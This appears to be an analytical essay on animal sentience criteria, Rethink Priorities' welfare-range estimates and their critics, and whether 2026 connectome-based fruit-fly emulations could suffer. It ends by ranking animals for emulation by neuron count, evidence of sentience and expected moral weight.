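| Sign | Weak form, seen in worms | Stronger form |
|---|---|---|
| Response to painkillers | Morphine reduces avoidance of heat | A drug reduces behaviour that is itself good evidence of pain |
| Trade-offs | Hunger makes worms cross a harmful barrier towards an odour | Bees choose between feeders from memory; crabs weigh shocks against several qualities of a shell |
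| Learning | Worms avoid an odour paired with acid | Goldfish avoid the places where they received shocks |

Grading the criteria lowers the worm's score. The stricter learning criterion reduces it from five to four, and it drops to three if the nerve ring isn't an integrative region. Three still counts as "substantial evidence". The score falls below that level only if we also reject the worm's trade-offs, which leaves nociceptors and a response to painkillers. A fly that lost its point for trade-offs would still have five. Graded criteria can therefore separate the worm from the fly without using neuron counts, although the worm prompted some of the grading.

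Someone who still thinks that 302 neurons are too few can add a minimum neuron count to the criteria. Irvine doesn't propose one, but the exact number hardly matters for most emulation work, because any minimum above 302 and below about 100,000 would exclude the worm and keep the zebrafish larva, the fly and the mouse. It would determine whether the smallest insects, whose brains have about 10,000 neurons, are included.

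A minimum neuron count should work only as a threshold, so a mouse should not score higher than a fly for having more neurons above it. The scorer should state the minimum as a separate assumption, so that others can remove it and see what changes. Because the worm could still be sentient, falling below the minimum should lower the estimated probability that an animal is sentient, but not to zero.

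## Combining the probability of sentience with the amount of suffering

Flies and octopuses score about the same on the eight criteria, but even if both are sentient, an octopus could suffer a thousand times as much as a fly, or no more than a fly. A moral weight therefore has to combine the score with an estimate of how much the animal can feel:

expected weight = probability of sentience × welfare range if sentient

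If a bee has a 50 percent chance of being sentient, and a sentient bee has a fifth of a human's welfare range, its expected weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. This calculation assumes that equal amounts of welfare matter equally, whichever animal they belong to. It also requires a numerical probability rather than a label like "strong evidence".

The most detailed attempt to estimate both numbers is the Moral Weight Project, which Rethink Priorities ran from May 2021 to October 2022. *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer, 2023) gives the project's results for 11 farmed species.

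### From traits to a welfare range

The project assumes hedonism, the view that only good and bad feelings affect welfare. An animal's welfare range then depends on how intense its best and worst feelings can be. Nobody can measure that directly, so the team asked what function feelings serve. Feelings might represent how good or bad something is for an animal, let it compare different options on one scale, or help it learn. Each of these possible functions suggests traits that could go with stronger feelings.

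Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* lists over 90 of these traits, including parental care, anxiety-like behaviour and reversal learning, which means dropping a learned response when it stops bringing a reward. Eleven researchers, among them entomologists and fish specialists, searched the literature for each trait in each species. They marked each trait "likely yes", "lean yes", "unknown", "lean no" or "likely no". If nobody had studied the species itself, they looked at its relatives.

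The researchers then checked whether they had treated the species alike. At first, honeybees had a "lean yes" for transitive inference (working out that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C), while pigs had a "lean no". The team found that experimenters had held pigs to a higher standard, so the team changed the pigs' mark to "lean yes".

Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* explains how the project turned these marks into numbers. The project ran 10,000 simulations for each species. For a trait marked "likely yes", each simulation drew a probability between 75 and 100 percent, and the animal had the trait with that probability. Unknown traits always counted as absent. Traits the team was confident about counted five times as much as the others.

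The simplest model adds up an animal's points and divides by the human total, assuming that humans have every trait. Suppose a list contains one high-confidence trait worth 5 points and five others worth 1 point each, so a human scores 10. An animal with the high-confidence trait and two others scores 7, so its welfare range is 0.7. Another model cubes the totals first, which reduces this animal's range to 0.34. Other models use only some of the traits, or divide the score for traits related to feeling by the score for cognitive ones.

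The 2023 estimates used eight such models, plus a ninth that set an animal's range equal to its neuron count divided by the human neuron count. All nine models had equal weight, so neuron count got one ninth of the total. Rethink Priorities left out four other models, including one that gave every species the same range, because critics could accuse the organisation of favouring animals if it included them.

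The project also adjusted for the speed of experience. If an animal has more moments of experience per second than we do, a minute of pain might contain more suffering. One possible sign of this is the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady to the animal. The project gave a 70 percent chance that differences in the speed of experience exist and matter, and a 40 percent chance that flicker rates roughly track them, so it applied 28 percent of the adjustment. With this adjustment, an animal's range can be larger than a human's.

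### Estimating the probability of sentience

For the other half of the formula, the probability of sentience, Duffy started from estimates that three researchers published in 2019. The simulation then compared the traits each animal showed with those that can operate unconsciously in humans. If the animal showed more of them, the simulation raised its probability of sentience.

The size of this change depended on an arbitrary choice of exponent. Duffy raised the ratio of the two totals to the power of one quarter, so the probability for an animal with twice the unconscious total rose by about 19 percent. Duffy accepts that an exponent of one half, which would have made the increase 41 percent, would have been equally justified. With the smaller exponent, the results stayed close to the 2019 opinions. The fruit fly's average probability went from 0.43 to 0.45, and the bee's from 0.45 to 0.47.

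Some animals didn't have a 2019 estimate, so Duffy borrowed one from another species. Salmon and carp started with the crab's probability, and silkworms, which are moth caterpillars, started with the earthworm's. This helps explain why salmon averaged 0.45 and chickens 0.88, so the gap is not a finding about fish.

### The published figures

The table gives the 2023 expected weights, with humans at 1. The range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and a zero means the figure was too small to show. The means come from Duffy's report, whose simulations differ very slightly from the published ones.

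| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005–1.031 | 0.484 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002–0.869 | 0.326 |
| Octopus | 0.213 | 0.004–1.471 | 0.349 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0–0.568 | 0.175 |
| Bee | 0.071 | 0–0.461 | 0.148 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0–0.513 | 0.136 |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0–0.491 | 0.119 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0–1.149 | 0.190 |
| Crab | 0.023 | 0–0.414 | 0.093 |
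| Black soldier fly | 0.013 | 0–0.196 | 0.044 |
| Silkworm | 0.002 | 0–0.073 | 0.018 |

An expected weight is a mean, although people usually quote the medians. The difference between the mean and the median is small for pigs and chickens and large for small animals. A shrimp's mean is six times its median because a few of the models produce a very high weight.

The low end of the chicken's range, 0.002, is the chicken's neuron count as a share of the human count, not the result of assuming that chickens have few of the traits. The neuron model makes up 11 percent of the mixture and gives far lower weights than the other models, so the bottom 5 percent comes entirely from it. Without it, the chicken's 5th percentile is 0.086. None of the ranges accounts for the possibility that the whole method is wrong.

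Rethink Priorities calls the figures placeholders and puts more trust in some rough conclusions, all of which assume that hedonism is true and that the animals are sentient. It is 65 percent confident that the pigs, chickens and fish have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of a human's. It is 60 percent confident that the invertebrates' welfare ranges are within a factor of 100 of those vertebrates' ranges. It thinks that no vertebrate on the list has more than double the range of another, and that the figures for fish are low mainly because of a lack of research.

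A welfare range includes pleasure as well as pain, so it isn't a direct measure of how much an animal can suffer. Suppose a human can feel anything from −50 to 50 and a chicken anything from −5 to 5. The chicken has a tenth of the human range and can suffer a tenth as much. If its feelings instead ran from −9 to 1, its range would be the same width, but it could suffer 18 percent as much as a human.

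To use a welfare range in a decision, we also need to know how much the animal's welfare would change within it. In Rethink Priorities' example, a caged hen is halfway down the negative part of her range, and moving her to a cage-free system would put her only a quarter of the way down. If her range is a tenth of a human's and both ranges are symmetrical, a year of this improvement is worth 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 years of healthy human life. If we replace the tenth with the published median of 0.332, it is worth 0.083 years.

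### The 2024 revision

*Weighing animal welfare* (Fischer, 2024), a book by the project's team, used a simpler mixture of three models. It gave 60 percent of the weight to a count of 48 traits, 30 percent to a model based on the number and density of neurons, and 10 percent to the equal-range model that the team had left out in 2023. Fischer has since said that the team stands behind only the book's figures.

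The book's mean weights are 0.44 for pigs, 0.40 for chickens, 0.27 for both octopuses and shrimp, 0.24 for carp and 0.073 for black soldier flies. The shrimp's mean is 1.4 times its 2023 mean, and the black soldier fly's is 1.7 times its 2023 mean. The shrimp's mean is also almost nine times its 2023 median, but most of that gap comes from comparing a mean with a median.

The equal-range model also sets a minimum expected weight. The book gives shrimp a 40 percent chance of being sentient, so this model alone adds 0.1 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.04 to a shrimp's weight. Even if the other two models had added nothing, 25 shrimp would have counted as much as one human.

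The book has no figures for silkworms or any other larva. Fischer says the models aren't suitable for animals that are extremely unlikely to be sentient, such as nematode worms, but gives no exact cutoff. So the method gives no weight for the nematode *C. elegans*. Neither version of the method covers mice or fruit flies.

### Why a chicken gets 0.33 instead of 0.003

A chicken has about 0.003 times as many cortical neurons as a human (counting the bird's pallium as cortex), so the project's estimate of 0.33 is roughly a hundred times what weighting by neuron count would give. Accounting for the probability of sentience slightly lowers the chicken's estimate, so it doesn't explain the difference.

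Most of the gap comes from counting each trait once. A chicken that can do reversal learning gets the same credit as a human who can, however many neurons each uses. With 90 equally weighted traits, an animal with just one would get a range of 0.011, so a simple count can't produce a figure as low as 0.003 for an animal with any of the traits. Cubing the totals can, but only if the animal has less than about 15 percent of the human score.

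Averaging keeps the result high. Removing the neuron model only raises the chicken's mean from 0.33 to 0.37. If we reversed the weights, so that neuron count got eight ninths and the trait models shared one ninth, the mean would still be about 0.04. It would fall to 0.006, twice the cortical figure, only if the trait models shared less than 1 percent of the weight.

The gap is far wider for insects. A honeybee has about 1/90,000 of a human's neurons but a mean weight of 0.148, more than 13,000 times that fraction. About 230 bees equal one chicken under linear neuron weighting, compared with just over two under the project's mean weights. Duffy's table gives the bee an even smaller share, equivalent to about 110,000 neurons. This seems to be a mistake, but either number adds almost nothing to the bee's mean weight.

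Despite these differences, the two methods rank animals similarly. Vasco Grilo found that the book's weights roughly follow neuron count raised to the power of 0.188, which accounts for 79 percent of their variation. If we extended that curve to animals the project didn't study, a mouse would count for about three fruit flies, compared with 500 if weights were proportional to neuron count. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, suggests that the correlation may arise because animals need more neurons to have more of the traits. If so, the correlation isn't independent evidence that more neurons make feelings stronger.

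### Objections to counting traits

Brobin argues that the results depend on which traits are on the list. If the list had 5,000 traits instead of 48, animals with more complex minds would probably score higher relative to other animals, because they have a greater number of specific abilities for the list to include. Marking traits as present or absent also hides large differences. Both shrimp and bonobos are social, for example, but bonobos have much more complicated social lives.

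Rethink Priorities accepts that many traits come in degrees. If there were ten levels of reversal learning and shrimp reached only the second, the estimate for shrimp could change a lot. But researchers rarely have the data to grade traits this way, and the team worried that grading a trait like parental care would mostly give higher scores to animals that behave like humans. The team kept doubtful traits because each one matters under some theory of feeling and it had no independent way to check the results.

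The list might be wrong, since there is no independent check on it, but that is no reason to think a longer list would be more accurate. The list already favours humans in one way, because the models count humans as having every trait on it. If the team had started with what bees can do, humans would have lacked some of the traits and scored lower.

More traits also may not mean a wider range. An animal that can feel shame as well as pain may be able to suffer more, if the two add up. But *The Welfare Range Table* notes that extreme pain might leave an animal no attention for shame. In that case, the capacity for shame wouldn't make its worst moment any worse.

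As with the eight criteria, little-studied animals get low scores. Suppose researchers have looked for 40 of 90 traits in a fish and found 30. Because untested traits count as absent, the fish scores 30 out of 90, or 0.33. If researchers tested for the other 50 and found them at the same rate, it would score 0.75. Rethink Priorities finds it implausible that bees have larger welfare ranges than salmon, but did not change the result because it had no principled way to correct it.

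The estimates may also be too high. Scientists tend to look for traits they expect to find, and journals prefer positive results, so the literature contains very few reports that an animal lacks a trait. The untested traits are probably absent more often than the tested ones. Rethink Priorities thinks this could justify reducing its estimates by 25 to 50 percent, but not by 90 percent.

Replying to Brobin, Fischer agreed with all of these limitations and pointed out that better data would probably raise the figures for fish and flies, while grading the traits would lower some figures. Fischer doesn't know which effect would be larger.

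Fischer also called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own. He said they make sense only if we already have general reasons to think that sentient animals have fairly similar ranges, and if we think that anyone who claims a large difference has to justify it. The project therefore can't be used to prove that a chicken's range is within a factor of ten of ours, because a similar belief was among the reasons for choosing the method. Someone who starts by assuming that feeling is proportional to neurons would have no reason to accept the trait models.

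Fischer defends the starting point by arguing that most of humans' unusual abilities seem to give us a greater variety of feelings, while under hedonism only the intensity matters. This is a fair reason to doubt that a human's worst pain is 390 times as bad as a chicken's. The argument is weaker for a fly, because we know much less about what a fly's feelings would be like.

### Does the probability of sentience matter for very small animals?

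In *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point* (April 2026), Buhler argued that people who want to prioritise shrimp and insects usually defend the wrong claim, by pointing to the animals' huge numbers and the evidence that they are sentient. Someone could be certain that shrimp feel pain and still think they feel it too faintly for their numbers to make up the difference. Buhler doesn't hold that view, and says that people who prioritise larger animals need an argument about welfare ranges just as much.

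The arithmetic supports Buhler. Duffy gives black soldier flies an average probability of sentience of 0.29, so proving that they are sentient would multiply their expected weight by about three and a half, whereas switching from linear neuron weighting to equal ranges would multiply it by 250,000.

Grilo (2026) had made a related point in March, arguing in *Are you overestimating the importance of the probability of sentience?* that the probabilities of sentience used by animal charities vary too little between species to matter much. A donor who wants a better chance of helping any animal at all might gain more by choosing a smaller organisation. In a comment on Buhler's post, Grilo added that people wear seatbelts even though driving 10 kilometres without one adds only a 1 in 73 million chance of death, which is far smaller than a 40 percent chance that shrimp are sentient.

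Derek Shiller disagreed with Buhler about what follows. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that simple brains have tiny welfare ranges, because we have no good theory of how neurons produce welfare. A shrimp's small brain makes it more likely that the shrimp feels nothing, but not much more likely that its feelings are faint if it is sentient. If there is a reasonable chance that a sentient shrimp's range is similar to ours, its expected range will also be large. On this view, estimates of how much an animal can suffer depend mostly on the evidence that it is sentient.

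Buhler replies that our ignorance about a shrimp's range may be a reason to suspend judgement rather than assume the range is similar to ours. Shiller's approach seems to give each animal the same range until evidence shows otherwise, but one could just as well start by giving each cell the same amount. Buhler suggests we might say only that a shrimp's range is between zero and about one. This reflects our ignorance but doesn't help someone who has to choose. Buhler allows that if we must start with a single number, giving every animal roughly the same range may be better than the alternatives.

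Grilo objected that an unsupported model can easily dominate an average. Suppose we ask seven-year-olds how gravity changes with distance, and 60 percent choose the correct exponent of −2, 20 percent choose −20 and 20 percent choose −200. The average is −45.2, far from the correct value. Grilo thinks the weights in Fischer's book are almost as arbitrary, since the book seems to spend only one line on them.

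The example shows that averaging guesses can go badly wrong. It doesn't show that low guesses are better, because we know the right answer for gravity only from measurements, and nobody can measure a shrimp's range. Grilo suggests giving a model less weight the larger the range it predicts. For ranges of 10^−100, 10^−10 and 1, the weights would be roughly 1, 10^−10 and 10^−100. But this means being almost certain that an animal feels next to nothing before looking at any evidence.

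This disagreement comes from two ideas of what pain is. Grilo thinks of it as a physical quantity like weight or charge, which would naturally be larger in a larger brain, and finds it hard to believe that a person the size of a galaxy would have the same welfare as anyone else. Shiller leans towards the view that pain's strength depends on its role in the animal, such as how much of the animal's attention it takes up. On this view, a fly could be in severe pain if the pain took up all its attention. Bostrom's example of the computer with thicker wires favours Shiller's view.

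Michael St Jules, who also replied to Buhler, pointed out that attention doesn't settle the matter, because a mind with a more detailed experience might have more attention for pain to take up, much as a larger screen has more pixels. We could compare the share of attention that pain takes up or the total amount. St Jules suspects that the choice depends on values and that no experiment could decide it.

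### Few feelings, but strong ones

Riccardo Zucco suggested in the same discussion that a simple mind might have few "keys" but "still hit each of them hard". A shrimp may be unable to feel shame, grief or boredom, and may experience little beyond good and bad, but its pain needn't be mild. Zucco is also suspicious of a theory that happens to give humans the most intense feelings of any animal, although linear weighting by whole-brain neuron count would rank elephants first.

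Nobody has shown that simple minds feel things this strongly, but the possibility is a problem for the Moral Weight Project. Many of the traits it uses indicate how many different things an animal can think, learn or feel, more than how strongly it feels them. If Zucco is right, a shrimp could have very few of these traits and still have a welfare range as wide as a human's.

If that were true of every sentient animal, the expected weights would be the probabilities of sentience. Duffy's average probabilities are 0.88 for a chicken, 0.47 for a bee, 0.45 for a fruit fly and 0.07 for *C. elegans*. Two fruit flies would then matter slightly more than one chicken, and about 13 worms would matter as much as one chicken.

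## Applying an animal's score to its emulation

A living fruit fly meets six of the eight criteria, and Duffy's simulations put its chance of being sentient at 45 percent. That figure doesn't automatically apply to a software model of the fly's brain. Perhaps no software can feel anything, and even if some can, the model may lack the features that met the criteria in the fly. Counting neurons won't reveal this, because a model can include every neuron in the fly's brain and leave out most of what those neurons do.

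### The principle of analogy

In 2014 Sandberg proposed a principle of analogy, under which an emulated animal should be treated like the original unless there is reason to think it lacks the relevant capacity. In a talk covered by Gizmodo, Sandberg described this as assuming that the emulation has the same mental processes as the original. On that assumption, if it would be wrong to pinch a mouse's tail for no reason, it would also be wrong to send the same signal into an emulated mouse.

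The case for the principle is that being careless with a program that can feel could cause a lot of suffering, while being kind to one that feels nothing only wastes some effort. The principle also lets people act before anyone has explained consciousness.

Live Science notes that some people hope virtual animals will replace real ones in laboratories. An emulation that reproduced an animal's response to injury more accurately would be a better replacement in medical research, but it would also be harder to argue that the emulation lacks the capacity to suffer.

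"Treat it like the animal" also has to mean more than giving the emulation the animal's legal status. Chomanski considers extending the US Animal Welfare Act to emulations and points out that the Act excludes rats and mice, the species that laboratories use most. An emulated mouse with a mouse's legal status would therefore get no protection from the Act.

Sandberg had in mind a copy that reproduces the brain's internal causes. For a copy like that, the animal's score is a sensible starting point. The fly models of 2026 reproduce only some of those causes, so whether the fly's score is a sensible starting point for them depends almost entirely on the "unless" condition.

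### How the 2026 fly models work

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that follows a taste to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. "We've uploaded a fruit fly," its co-founder Michael Andregg wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the work more modestly, as combining models that other researchers had published.

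The brain has about 140,000 simulated neurons and 50 million connections, taken from the connectome of a female fly. Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which works like this:

1. The neuron stores one number, its voltage.
2. Signals from other neurons raise or lower the voltage, which otherwise leaks back towards its resting level.
3. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and the voltage resets.
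4. The spike changes the voltage of every neuron it connects to, by an amount proportional to the number of synapses between them.

Suppose each synapse adds 0.25 millivolts and a neuron spikes at 7 millivolts above rest. A neighbour with 28 synapses onto it can trigger it with one spike. A neighbour with 10 synapses needs at least three spikes in quick succession.

The brain model contains little besides the wiring, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Every neuron has the same threshold, leak and delay. The model's designers chose one constant for synapse strength by trial and error and used it for the whole brain. Even so, switching on the sugar-sensing neurons activates the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Andregg puts the model's "behavior accuracy" at 91 percent and takes this as a sign of how much information the wiring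 holds.

Software outside the copied brain produces much of the behavior in the video. A fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and Eon uses only a handful. Two types steer, for example, and another sets the speed. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then control each leg's movements. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The model also receives signals from a simulated visual system, but Eon calls these somewhat "decorative" because they barely affect the fly's behavior.

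On 3 September, Google's Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented a better map, the connectome of a male fly, in *5 amazing visuals*. In the scientific paper, Berg and colleagues count 166,700 neurons, including those of the nerve cord, which Eon's map lacks. With the cord mapped, modellers could in principle follow a signal from the fly's skin to its brain and then to its muscles, instead of choosing the links by hand.

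Hobbyists began using the map to build models that play video games. By 6 September, a software engineer, Alex Wormuth, was training one to play *Doom*, according to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026). Each frame of the game stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and the resulting activity works the controls. A day later, Jessica Paquette posted a video of a similar model playing *Super Mario 64*, in which Mario repeatedly bumps into walls.

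### What the models leave out

Eon says that internal state, learning and hormonal changes are "largely missing" from its model. A living fly's response to sugar depends on whether it is hungry, has just mated or remembers a shock, but Eon's fly responds in much the same way every time. Its connections never change, so it can't form long-term memories.

The emulated neurons are also much simpler than real ones. An integrate-and-fire model treats every neuron as a single spiking unit, although some neurons in a living fly send graded signals or have semi-independent parts. Chemicals such as dopamine can change how a whole circuit behaves, but in the model, the chemical a neuron releases determines only whether its signals raise or lower the next neuron's voltage.

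Collins's estimates give some idea of how much detail simple neurons leave out. He estimated that a fly brain made of them would need about a billion calculations per second, and that a biologically realistic one with the same number of neurons would need roughly a million times as many. He thought integrate-and-fire neurons, the kind Eon used, were "almost certainly too far simplified" for a realistic insect emulation.

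These omissions might matter even more in a mouse. Mineault notes that fly brains differ little between individuals and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does comes from learning. A model with fixed wiring and no learning would therefore probably miss more of what a mouse's brain does than of what a fly's does.

### The eight criteria for a model fly

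The table applies the criteria to a model that combines the male connectome with Eon's kind of neuron. "Present in the wiring" means the map contains the structure. "Absent" means the model lacks something the criterion requires. "Untestable" means we could run a test, but the result would mostly reflect the programmer's choices.

| Criterion | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Present in the wiring | The map includes the fibres of the body's sensory neurons |
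| 2. Integrative brain regions | Present in the wiring | The map includes the mushroom bodies and the central complex |
| 3. Integrated nociception | Present in the wiring | The map includes the routes from the nerve cord to the brain |
| 4. Analgesia | Absent | The neurons have no receptors for a drug to act on |
| 5. Motivational trade-offs | Untestable | The programmer sets the strength of both the harm and the reward |
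| 6. Flexible self-protection | Untestable | The programmer would have to decide what counts as a wound |
| 7. Associative learning | Absent | The connections never change |
| 8. Analgesia preference | Absent | It requires both a response to painkillers and learning |

Eon's own model does slightly worse, because its map stops at the neck and Eon describes inputs for taste, smell, touch and sight but none for injury.

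The trade-offs criterion, for example, is untestable in the model. If we offered the model sugar on a hot surface, we would have to choose how fast the sugar neurons and the heat neurons fire, and Eon admits that it chose such numbers by hand, somewhat arbitrarily. The simulated fly may retreat if we make the heat neurons fire quickly and stay to eat if we slow them down, so we would learn only about our own settings. A fixed network could at best add up the two signals, which is the weak kind of trade-off that nematode worms make.

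Wormuth's *Doom* project may be an exception on learning. Whenever the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons of a type that helps living flies remember punishment. If this changes the model's connections, the model has a learning rule and might earn the seventh point. So far there is little sign of learning. Slashdot's *Male Fruit Fly Brain Trained to Play Doom* (2026) reprints a PC Gamer report that the fly was still "not very good" on round 6,385.

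If we count the untestable criteria as open, the model's final score could be from three to five, compared with six to eight for a living fly. Its neuron count is unchanged, so under linear weighting it would have the same moral weight as the living fly. A model of the male fly would get about a fifth more weight than Eon's model, only because the male map includes the nerve cord.

Even three points is too many. Three points would count as "substantial evidence" of sentience in an animal, but the emulation earns all three for its wiring. A stored copy of the connectome would earn the same three points without being run, and nobody thinks a stored file is in pain. Finding a pathway in a living animal is good evidence because we already know that the cells work. In a model, we also have to show that the pathway carries signals much as it does in the fly.

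To test this directly, researchers could record from the neurons of a living fly while heating its leg, stimulate the matching neurons in the model, and see whether activity spreads in the same way. If it did, the first three points would mean a lot more.

### Behaviour produced by training

A model can also receive too much credit. A virtual fly trained to limp, rub a burned antenna or avoid a place where it was hurt would seem to meet several of the behavioural criteria.

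The game demos show how easily this can happen. The creator of the fly that plays *Beat Saber*, a game in which players hit blocks in time to music, trained it on replays of one song. Mineault reports that the fly makes little use of what it sees and can't play other songs. Other hobbyists either trained a flexible program added on top of the connectome or let training change the connectome's own connections. Mineault says the connectome is "beside the point" in these cases.

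The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* describes a stranger example. In response to Eon, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton's team connected a simulation of the *C. elegans* connectome to a virtual fly's body. After training, the worm's network could make the fly's body walk. Worms have no legs, so this ability must have come from the training rather than the worm's wiring.

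Behaviour is evidence of feeling only if feeling might help to explain it. Nobody teaches a bumblebee to groom a burned antenna, and one possible explanation is that the antenna hurts. If a model does the same because its programmer rewarded it for doing so, the training fully explains the behaviour. A developer who wanted a calmer fly could also train a model of one not to struggle, so a model that doesn't struggle isn't necessarily comfortable.

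Before giving a model a point for a behaviour, a scorer should check that nobody trained the model to produce it. If the model was trained at all, the scorer can ask the developers to repeat the training with scrambled wiring, or with another animal's wiring, as Brunton's team did. If the rewired model does just as well, the behaviour is not evidence about the fly's circuits. The feeding response in the fly model would probably pass this check, since nobody adjusted individual connections to produce it. But extending the mouthparts towards sugar is a reflex, and none of the eight criteria gives points for reflexes.

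### Could a virtual fly feel anything?

Mineault is the firmest of the sceptics. He wrote his article partly because people online had begun to worry that hobbyists were torturing a fly, and he states flatly that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". His technical points are a strong argument that these models are not copies of a fly's mind. They don't quite justify his claim that the models aren't conscious, because a crude model could in theory feel something that no fly feels. I would be surprised if it did, but no test rules it out.

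Andregg calls the Eon fly "a real uploaded animal". He says that nobody knows what it experiences, but that Eon takes the possibility of experience seriously and is working on giving the fly a rich environment. His reasoning is close to the principle of analogy, but it depends on Eon having uploaded an animal, and the company's own list of missing parts is a good reason to doubt that. Trym Braathen, posting on a forum for effective altruists, first thought that a fully copied fly brain should in theory feel pleasure and pain, but became much less confident after reading Eon's technical account.

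In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026), the blogger Matt Webb thinks the connectome is probably not sentient but still feels uneasy about the games. He worries that people who get used to treating a fly's brain as a toy may do the same with a cat's, or with later software that can feel. He doesn't want the experiments to stop, and admits that laboratories have killed countless real flies for lesser reasons. His argument is about the habits people form, so it holds even if there is no chance that the present models feel anything.

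Collins cited integrated information theory to support the idea that an accurate insect emulation could be conscious. But that theory applies to the physical hardware, and an ordinary computer's chips are not connected like a fly's neurons, whatever program they run. The theory therefore gives more support to emulations on neuromorphic hardware, whose circuits are laid out more like a brain. Collins was also writing about far more detailed models than Eon's.

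*The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint that appeared on the day of Andregg's announcement, goes further and argues that Eon's fly makes digital suffering measurable. It defines "mousing" as creating something that can suffer, as a means to an end, without taking responsibility for it. It cites three experiments on genetically altered mice as evidence that an animal's capacity to suffer depends on how it became intelligent, not on how intelligent it is. Two of those experiments altered a receptor and an enzyme, neither of which is in Eon's model. If small chemical changes like these can alter how much a mouse suffers, a model without any chemistry is a poor way to measure suffering.

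Some philosophers think that no software can feel, however detailed it is. John Searle held that consciousness depends on the brain's "biological causal powers", although *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) includes the complaint that he asserted these powers without explaining them. Eric Mandelbaum, whom Chomanski cites, raises the more specific possibility that consciousness arises from the way neurons convert signals between electrical and chemical forms. An emulation would then have to copy the brain in much finer detail than supporters of emulation expect, perhaps below the level of whole neurons. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a milder view, called "biological analogy", which treats each departure from living systems as a reason for doubt but doesn't require a perfect copy.

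### From the animal's probability to the emulation's

One way to use all this is to multiply three probabilities:

chance that the emulation is sentient = chance that the animal is sentient × chance that software can feel × chance that the copy keeps what feeling requires

Duffy gives the fruit fly a score of 0.45. If we assume a 50 percent chance that software can feel, and a 5 percent chance that a model like Eon's keeps whatever feeling requires, the result is 0.45 × 0.5 × 0.05, or about 0.01. Both percentages are invented. The chance that software can feel is the same for a fly and a mouse on the same kind of computer, so it cancels out when we compare them. But the chance that a model keeps what feeling requires can differ a great deal between two models, even of the same animal.

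A low chance of sentience doesn't mean that any suffering would be mild. A faulty emulation might lack the inhibition that Khuong's flies lost after injury, or have a pain signal that never switches off. The scorer should therefore lower the probability of sentience when parts are missing, without automatically lowering the welfare range.

The probability will also change as the models improve. Researchers who follow the detail-first strategy will add learning, hormones and more realistic neurons to the fly model. If they copied everything that feeling requires, the probability in this example would rise from about 0.01 to 0.225, even though the model would still have 140,000 neurons.

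## Comparing the order by brain size with the order by evidence

A team that wants to risk as little suffering as possible could emulate the worm, zebrafish larva, fruit fly, honeybee and mouse in order of neuron count. It could instead order them by the evidence that they are sentient, or by expected weight, which combines the probability of sentience with the amount of suffering. The table shows all three orders, from lowest to highest, with the animal to emulate first at the top.

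| Place | By neuron count | By evidence of sentience | By expected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worm (302) | Worm (2 to 4 criteria, graded strictly) | Worm |
| 2 | Zebrafish larva (100,000) | Honeybee (5 criteria) | Zebrafish larva, tied |
| 3 | Fruit fly (140,000) | Fruit fly (6 criteria), tied | Fruit fly, tied |
| 4 | Honeybee (960,000) | Zebrafish larva (assumed), tied | Honeybee |
| 5 | Mouse (70 million) | Mouse (assumed) | Mouse |

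The mouse and the zebrafish larva have no score because the reviewers who used the eight criteria mostly looked at invertebrates. It's safe to put the mouse last, since few researchers doubt that mammals can suffer. The larva's place is provisional. Adult fish show some of the signs (trout rub an injured spot against gravel, for example), but a zebrafish larva is only about a week old, and in insects age makes a large difference to the score. Barrett and colleagues report that young flies meet three or four criteria, compared with six for adults, and that researchers know much less about the young.

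The last column uses Duffy's average probabilities of sentience, which are 0.07 for the worm, 0.45 for the fruit fly and 0.47 for the bee. Duffy didn't cover zebrafish or mice, so the zebrafish larva is given Duffy's 0.45 for carp, and the mouse is given an assumed 0.9, close to Duffy's 0.91 for cows.

### When two animals swap places

Suppose animal *i* has a smaller brain than animal *j*. If *p* is the probability of sentience, *N* the neuron count, *H* the human neuron count and *a* the exponent that links neurons to welfare range, then *i* should move behind *j* when its expected weight is higher:

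*p*(*i*) × (*N*(*i*) / *H*)^*a* > *p*(*j*) × (*N*(*j*) / *H*)^*a*

The human count cancels out, which leaves

*p*(*i*) / *p*(*j*) > (*N*(*j*) / *N*(*i*))^*a*

So the animal with the smaller brain has to be more likely to be sentient, by a large enough factor to make up for having fewer neurons. For each pair of neighbours, the table shows the factor required and the factor calculated from the probabilities above.

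| Smaller and larger brain | Factor needed at *a* = 1 | At *a* = 0.5 | At *a* = 0 | Actual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm and zebrafish larva | 331 | 18 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Zebrafish larva and fruit fly | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fruit fly and honeybee | 6.9 | 2.6 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Honeybee and mouse | 73 | 8.5 | 1 | 0.52 |

On these figures, the probability of sentience rises with neuron count, so no pair of animals changes order, although the zebrafish larva and the fly are too close to separate. The factor needed is never below 1 for any exponent of zero or more, so an animal with fewer neurons and a lower probability of sentience always stays in front. People who disagree about the exponent can therefore agree on the order.

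The sizes of the gaps would still depend on *a*. One run of a mouse emulation has the same expected weight as about 1,000 fly runs at *a* = 1, 45 at *a* = 0.5 and two at *a* = 0. For a bee emulation, the figures are seven, 2.7 and one.

### The fruit fly and the honeybee

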